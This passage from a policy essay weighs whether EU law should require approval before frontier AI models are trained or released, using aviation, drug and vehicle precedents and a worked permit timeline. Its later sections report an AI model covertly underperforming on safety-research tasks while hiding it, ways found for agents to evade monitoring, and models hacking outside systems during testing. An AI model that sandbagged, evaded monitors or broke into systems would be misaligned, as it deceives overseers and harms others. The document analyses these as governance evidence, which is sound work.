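Cars are regulated differently. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, requires a carmaker to have a management system for software updates. An approval authority examines this system and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. For each update, the carmaker must assess whether it affects a feature covered by the car's type-approval, such as the brakes. If the update could make the approval inaccurate, the carmaker must return to the authority for an extension or a new approval before releasing the update.

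| Rules | Who reviews planned changes in advance | What an important unplanned change requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, internal control | The provider | A new self-assessment |
| AI Act, notified body | The notified body | A new assessment or a supplement to the certificate |
| Code of Practice | The model's developer | An updated risk assessment and Model Report |
| US medical devices | The FDA, if the manufacturer submits a plan | Usually a new application if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
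| UN vehicle rules | The approval authority checks the update process | An extension or a new approval if the change affects the type-approval |

Both foreign systems depend on an authority that already approves the product, so the EU could not simply add them to internal control. They also focus on deliberate changes and would not by themselves detect drift. But the EU could adopt the software identification numbers in the UN rules without requiring approval. Carmakers use these numbers, which inspectors can read, to link the software in a vehicle to the version its type-approval covers. A similar number for high-risk AI would show which employers or hospitals were using a faulty version, and whether a vendor was still selling the design it had released before the rules applied.

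## 2023 to 2026: proposals to require approval for frontier AI

A company that follows the Code of Practice can release a model on the same day it sends the AI Office its risk assessment. Since 2023 several researchers have argued that a public authority should have to approve the release first. Some official statements sound as if the law already required this. On 14 September 2026 the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said companies had to prove that their services were safe for citizens in order to operate in the EU, according to *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. For frontier models this is true only in a loose sense, because the company does not have to convince the AI Office before release.

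### Licences for models and for systems

Anderljung and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, proposed that a company might need a government licence to release a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one. They gave three reasons for licensing development: somebody could steal or leak a model before release, companies often use new models internally first, and some models may never go on general sale. A development licence could require the company to protect the model from theft and assess the risks before each training run. US law similarly requires a special certificate for experimental aircraft before anyone can test them.

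Anderljung and colleagues did not want licences for the models of 2023. They thought licensing was justified only if evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other forms of regulation seemed inadequate. The hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026 are some evidence for the first condition. They are weaker evidence that other regulation is inadequate, because the AI Office could not enforce the existing rules until August.

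Malgieri and Pasquale would license high-risk AI more generally, including recruitment software. *From Transparency to Justification* (2022) called for a "presumption of unlawfulness", the reverse of a presumption of conformity. A high-risk model would be illegal until its developer had justified it. *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023) would require the provider to show security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. A public authority would decide, and the provider's justification, or a summary, would be public. Licensing could start with the largest companies, for example those whose systems affect more than a million people, and fees could help pay for the reviewers.

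They also point out that a ban after release can do harm. In early 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT and restricted Replika, a companion chatbot, and some users who had come to depend on them were distressed. The harm would be greater with a frontier model that thousands of businesses had built into their products, so an authority might hesitate to withdraw it even with good evidence for doing so. But the tests they propose suit a system such as recruitment software better than a general-purpose model, which has no single purpose.

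### Approval on the model of drugs or aircraft

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), examined drug-style approval with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They defined approval regulation as licensing that depends on legally required experiments, and found that simply copying the drug system would work badly for frontier AI. A drug is a fixed compound, but an AI product is hard to define when its developer keeps changing the model and other companies build on it. Regulators also cannot list AI's possible harms and assign probabilities to them. They thought regulators could learn enough from lighter rules and better tests to overcome some of these problems.

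*Certified Safe* (2024) instead models approval on aircraft certification. A new aircraft design goes from drawings to a prototype, then to tests and into service, and a frontier model goes through similar stages. The regulator would authorise training before it began. During training, the regulator and the company would agree on requirements for release and an experiment to test each one. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a "deployment card" with conditions for the model's use. The proposal was written for the United States, but most of its steps could work in the EU.

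*Certified Safe* also argues that any regulator with the power to order recalls is "an approval regulator in all but name", because companies will want its agreement before they launch. The AI Office has had that power since August 2026, but calling it an approval regulator seems too strong. To order a recall, the Office must gather evidence and justify its decision while people are using the model, whereas an approval system keeps the model off the market until the company produces the evidence.

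### Safety cases

Some proposals would base approval on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Nuclear power plant operators have long prepared safety cases. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), interest in safety cases for frontier AI has grown since 2024, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made them part of its research programme. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks.

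Suppose a company claims that releasing its model would not make a biological attack significantly more likely. The company could argue that the model cannot help with the difficult laboratory steps, or that it can but safeguards prevent it from doing so. The first argument needs evidence that the testers drew out the model's full ability. The second needs evidence that skilled attackers failed to get past the safeguards, and that nobody can steal the model and remove them. A reviewer can then challenge one step at a time, which is easier than judging a collection of test scores. For instance, if the testers had only two days with the model, the first argument may fail even though every score looks reassuring.

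A safety case is still the company's own argument, and it can be persuasive even if it leaves out an important scenario. According to the same paper, AI developers have presented such arguments at the point of deployment to justify why a system does not display dangerous capabilities. By then the company has paid for training and has a strong reason to find that the model is safe.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes starting earlier and tightening the rules in stages. Companies would first notify the government of planned training runs. Later they might have to submit a safety case for each run, covering the expected capabilities, security and plans for testing. Eventually they might need permission to start, as they do for rocket launches and certain dangerous biological experiments. The EU has reached the first stage by requiring companies to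 notify the Commission.

### Proposals in the EU

In an informal discussion paper in October 2026, Hungary made the most far-reaching proposal by an EU government. *Tanács Zoltán* (Bede, 2026) reports that the proposal would create a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts who could join a company's work during development and testing. The experts could assess risks and, if necessary, slow or stop the development of a model they considered dangerous. On 1 December, Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, said that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough.

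Under this proposal, development would need no permit and would continue unless the experts vetoed it, so they would have to notice a problem in time. They would be in a good position to do so, and they could examine models that a company never intends to release. But most frontier developers have their main laboratories in the United States, where EU officials have no power to enter, so the team would need the companies' consent or an agreement with the US government to gain access. Experts who work beside a company's staff for years may also come to share its outlook. Anderljung and colleagues suggest rotating regulators between posts and making them wait before they take a job in the industry.

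Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, proposes a smaller step. The AI Office would publish a list of the judgements developers have to make that science cannot settle, and each company would have to state what it decided on each one and why. For example, when OpenAI measured what GPT-6 Astra could do, it counted a refusal as a success, assuming the model could do the task and had declined. That is a cautious choice, but another company could count refusals as failures, which would make its model appear less dangerous. The list would make it possible to compare two companies' results, which an approving authority would also need to do, but it would not stop a release.

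*EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (The News International, 2026) reports that on 16 September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said she would invite the main frontier companies to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to "pace the frontier". In a debate on 22 October, members of the European Parliament broadly supported international cooperation, and several compared AI's potential risks to those of nuclear weapons. They disagreed about how far governments should regulate AI and how much responsibility its developers should bear, according to Soares's *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (2026). None of this had become a formal proposal to require approval by early December.

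### One design, worked through for a single model

The example company from the discussion of the Code of Practice commits to its training run on 1 February 2027 and hopes to release the model on 1 September. The procedure below adapts the approval process for aircraft to EU institutions. Its time limits are assumptions, chosen to show how long approval might delay a release.

| Stage | What the company submits | What the AI Office decides | Time limit |
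|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Planned computation, forecast of capabilities, protection against theft, test plan, conditions for stopping | Whether the company can train and contain the model safely | 30 working days |
| During training | Test results from intermediate versions | Which tests the model must pass before release; whether training can continue if a result exceeds the forecast | 5 working days after an unexpected result |
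| Before internal use | Tests for hacking and loss of control, plan for monitoring the model | Whether staff may use the model for ordinary work | 15 working days |
| Before release | Full safety case, outside evaluators' reports, access to the model | Whether the company may release the model, to whom and on what conditions | 60 working days |

If the company applies on 1 February, it has a decision on training by 15 March. It can reserve chips and prepare data in the meantime, so this review may not delay it. But if it submits its final safety case on 1 September, when it would otherwise have released the model, the last review may delay the release until 24 November. The company could shorten the delay by sending evidence as each test finishes.

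The AI Office would choose the outside evaluators and the company would pay them. The Scientific Panel would give an opinion on each release. The company would have to show that the model, with its safeguards in place, created no unacceptable risk in any of the Code's four compulsory areas, such as biological weapons or loss of control. If the evidence left serious doubt, the AI Office would refuse permission. Under the present rules, the company mostly gets the benefit of the doubt, because the Office needs grounds to act.

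The law would also have to specify what the AI Office compares the model with. Anderljung and colleagues suggest treating a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk compared with what people could do without it. But if the comparison includes what people could do with competitors' models, each company can argue that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one released, and after ten such releases the total increase in risk could be large. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year, would avoid this, although it would become less realistic over time.

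A permit could come with conditions. The company might have to offer the model only to vetted users for three months, keep the parameters private, and test the model again before connecting it to new tools. The permit could also cover planned updates within set limits, as the FDA allows for medical devices. Otherwise, a company that updates its model every month would almost always be waiting for a decision.

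An approval system also needs a rule for missed deadlines. In the United States, a 1938 law gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and lawmakers extended this to 180 days in 1962. An overloaded office will let models through without review if a missed deadline counts as approval, and will block safe ones if it counts as refusal. In this design, the AI Office could extend the review once, by 20 working days, and would have to publish its reasons. After that, the company could challenge the Office's failure to act in the EU courts, but the case could easily take longer than the useful life of the model.

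For the same reason, a company that was refused permission would need a faster way to appeal than going to court. It could appeal first to a board of appeal with technical members, which would decide within 30 working days, and then to the General Court. The model would stay off the market during the appeal. The EU's aviation and chemicals agencies already have boards of appeal.

Finally, the AI Office could suspend a permit at once if the company broke a condition or the model did something the safety case had ruled out, such as escaping its test environment. The Office would then have ten working days to hear the company and lift or confirm the suspension.

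| Step | What the Act already allows | What would need new legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Notification of models above the threshold; requests for information | A duty to wait for permission |
| Internal use | Risk assessment during development, for companies that signed the Code | Clear rules for unreleased models; a permit for internal use |
| Release | The Model Report, due by the release date; testing by the AI Office | A ban on release until the AI Office has decided |
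| Conditions | Orders to reduce a serious risk or restrict a model | Conditions on every release, set in advance |
| Appeal | Challenges to Commission decisions in the EU courts | A technical board of appeal |
| Suspension | Orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Suspension as soon as a condition is broken |

The Commission could not introduce this procedure alone. It can adjust the computation threshold, but Parliament and the Council would have to add a duty to obtain permission. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before release. Unless they changed that rule, the two earliest permits would have an uncertain legal basis.

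The next version of the Code could move closer to an approval requirement without a new law. It could require signatories to submit the Model Report 60 working days before release instead of on the day. The AI Office would then have time to read it, ask questions and test the model, although it still could not refuse permission. A company that disliked the wait could leave the Code, or decline to sign it, as Meta did, and demonstrate compliance by other means.

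### Can a presumption work without an agreed level of risk?

A permit system can still use presumptions, as the EU Aviation Safety Agency does with its voluntary means of compliance. The agency's guidance for large aircraft also sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk, under which a failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can work towards that figure because they have decades of data on how often pumps, valves and computers fail.

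Frontier AI has no such figure. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major framework for regulating AI defines "acceptable risk" in measurable terms or specifies how to verify that a product stays below it. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the AI Act leaves part of the assessment of concrete risks to the provider or deployer, and the Code does much the same for frontier models.

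Choosing a figure would not solve the problem, because somebody would have to measure it. Suppose the law required 95% confidence that a model's safeguards fail on fewer than one dangerous request in a million. If the safeguards fail with probability *p* and the testers see no failures, the formula from the heart valve example gives the number of independent tests they need:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

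For *p* = 10^−6, that is about 3 million tests without a failure. A computer can generate that many requests, but the result holds only if they resemble those that real attackers will make. Attackers look for phrasing that nobody tested and share what they find. One successful method can then work thousands of times, so the failures are not independent. The calculation also applies only to individual answers, and nobody knows how many harmful answers it would take to cause a catastrophe.

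A presumption of conformity could still work for parts of the safety case. A standard could describe how to protect a model's parameters from theft, how long testers need with a model, or how to report results so that others can check them. A company that followed the standard would not have to defend those choices, and the AI Office could spend its time on harder questions. The presumption should not extend to whether the model itself is acceptably safe. If following a standard on test methods created that presumption, the committee that wrote the standard would in effect have decided how much catastrophic risk the public should accept.

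The law could also use a presumption against the company, as it does with the computation threshold. For example, a model that could carry out a complete cyberattack on a well-protected network might be presumed too dangerous for general release until the company showed that its safeguards worked. This requires agreeing on a warning sign, which is easier than agreeing on an acceptable probability of disaster.

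Somebody would still have to make the final judgement. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) includes reasonableness among its principles for deciding how much risk management is enough. A reasonableness test lets the authority weigh benefits, costs and the available safeguards, but it also gives the authority wide discretion. A company therefore could not be sure its model would be approved before spending hundreds of millions of euros on training. An early decision on the requirements for release, as in *Certified Safe*, would reduce this uncertainty but not remove it.

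### How companies decided on releases in 2026

Developers already restrict access to some models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was much better at hacking than its predecessors. Anthropic asked these organisations to use the model to secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but was less sure of the practical gain in finding them. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

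In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes the company's safety chief saying that the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a system of internal permits, in which a model needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. The company now also prepares safety cases. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

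These stages closely resemble the procedure above, which weakens the claim that approval could not fit the way companies develop models. But the stages do not show that companies will always stop when they should. Martino Lena points out that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra although it had found the model's reasoning harder to monitor than before. OpenAI relied mainly on the model's underlying alignment and said it would not accept any further loss of monitorability. Nobody outside OpenAI had to approve the decision, though an outside authority might have reached the same one.

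The EU got access to these models late, or there is little public record of its access. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which is separate from the AI Office, tested Anthropic's Mythos 5. It received access in September after months of negotiation, although selected partners had been using the model since June. According to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), ENISA had earlier received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, but the Commission's spokesman did not say whether this was before their release. There is no public record that the AI Office tested Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 or either Astra model before anyone outside the companies could use it. The UK's AISI, which depends on voluntary cooperation, had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario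 Amodei, committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company.

The US government has also relied on voluntary commitments. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against. An audit of internal controls can also miss a dangerous product, as happened in the breast implant scandal.

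### Would approval make frontier AI safer?

Approval is most valuable where later action cannot undo the harm. A fine cannot bring back people who have died in an epidemic, and an order to withdraw a model is useless once thousands of people have copied its parameters. One objection is that a review can prevent only the harms it foresees, and that some harm occurs before release. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during testing. Requiring approval only for release would not have prevented this, but a security review before training or testing might have found the weakness.

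Approval also gives companies a reason to produce evidence. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine after checking its taste, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous, and more than 100 people died. Congress then required companies to submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug. Frontier developers test far more than that company did, but they choose which tests to run and who may check them.

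Outside checks can find problems quickly. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), the evaluation group METR reports that in three weeks, two researchers with deep access to OpenAI's monitoring found several ways for an AI agent to avoid it. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring some of its training when they started, which it has since corrected. Opponents of licensing can fairly reply that this happened without a licence, but it depended on OpenAI inviting the researchers, and a company with more to hide could choose not to invite anyone.

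A serious objection to requiring approval is that current tests are weak. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test or objects to the task. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some tasks when they were presented as safety research, that the model did not disclose this, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. An authority that relied on such a model's test results could approve something dangerous, and its approval would make the public more confident than the evidence justified.

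Supporters can answer that self-assessment uses the same tests, so refusing to create an approval system does not improve the tests. An authority that has doubts can also grant a limited permit, for example for a few hundred vetted users whose activity the company monitors closely. This works well for a service the company controls, but it doesn't help if the model conceals an ability until it has wider access. Only better test methods can solve that problem.

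Reviewers are scarce. The AI Office's safety unit has more than 40 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If ten companies each released four frontier models a year, and five specialists spent 12 weeks reviewing each model, the reviews would take 2,400 person-weeks, or about 55 people working 44 weeks a year. That may be more people than the whole safety unit has for all its tasks. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes the Office's difficulty in finding people to low pay, slow procedures and pressure to recruit from many member states.

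Fees could pay for more staff, and outside evaluators could do much of the testing. The Office could also limit full reviews to models with significant new capabilities, and handle small updates under the conditions of an existing permit. But the best evaluators often work for the companies or depend on them for contracts, so more funding alone would not make the reviewers independent.

A 12-week wait would put European users at a disadvantage. Experts who advised the European Commission noted that frontier development is concentrated overseas and that less advanced models are an imperfect substitute. A hospital or software company might have to use an older model while its American competitors used the new one, and defenders against cyberattacks would lose time too. Developers might also decide not to offer their models in the EU. But Europeans already face delays without an approval system.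 ENISA, for example, received Mythos 5 three months after the first partners. A permit for defensive use could come within days, and a 12-week review is much shorter than the six to ten months that the FDA takes to review a new drug.

Licensing can also protect large companies from competition, because they can afford lawyers and evaluators and may know the officials. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported licensing requirements before the US Senate in 2023, which could reflect honest concern, commercial interest or both. The usual reply is that only rich companies can train frontier models anyway. This is persuasive for a high threshold, but much less so for the EU's, which hundreds of models could exceed within a few years. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies to help smaller developers comply, but a higher threshold or one based on capabilities would spare most of them the procedure.

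Approval is hardest to apply to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. After release, the developer cannot limit who uses the model, monitor its use or withdraw it, so a conditional permit would have little effect and the authority has to make one final decision. It would probably refuse more often, which would hurt researchers and small firms that rely on free models. A developer outside the EU could also publish the parameters on a foreign website without seeking approval. The EU could forbid European businesses to sell products based on an unapproved model and order hosting services in the EU to remove it, but it could not stop people from downloading copies elsewhere.
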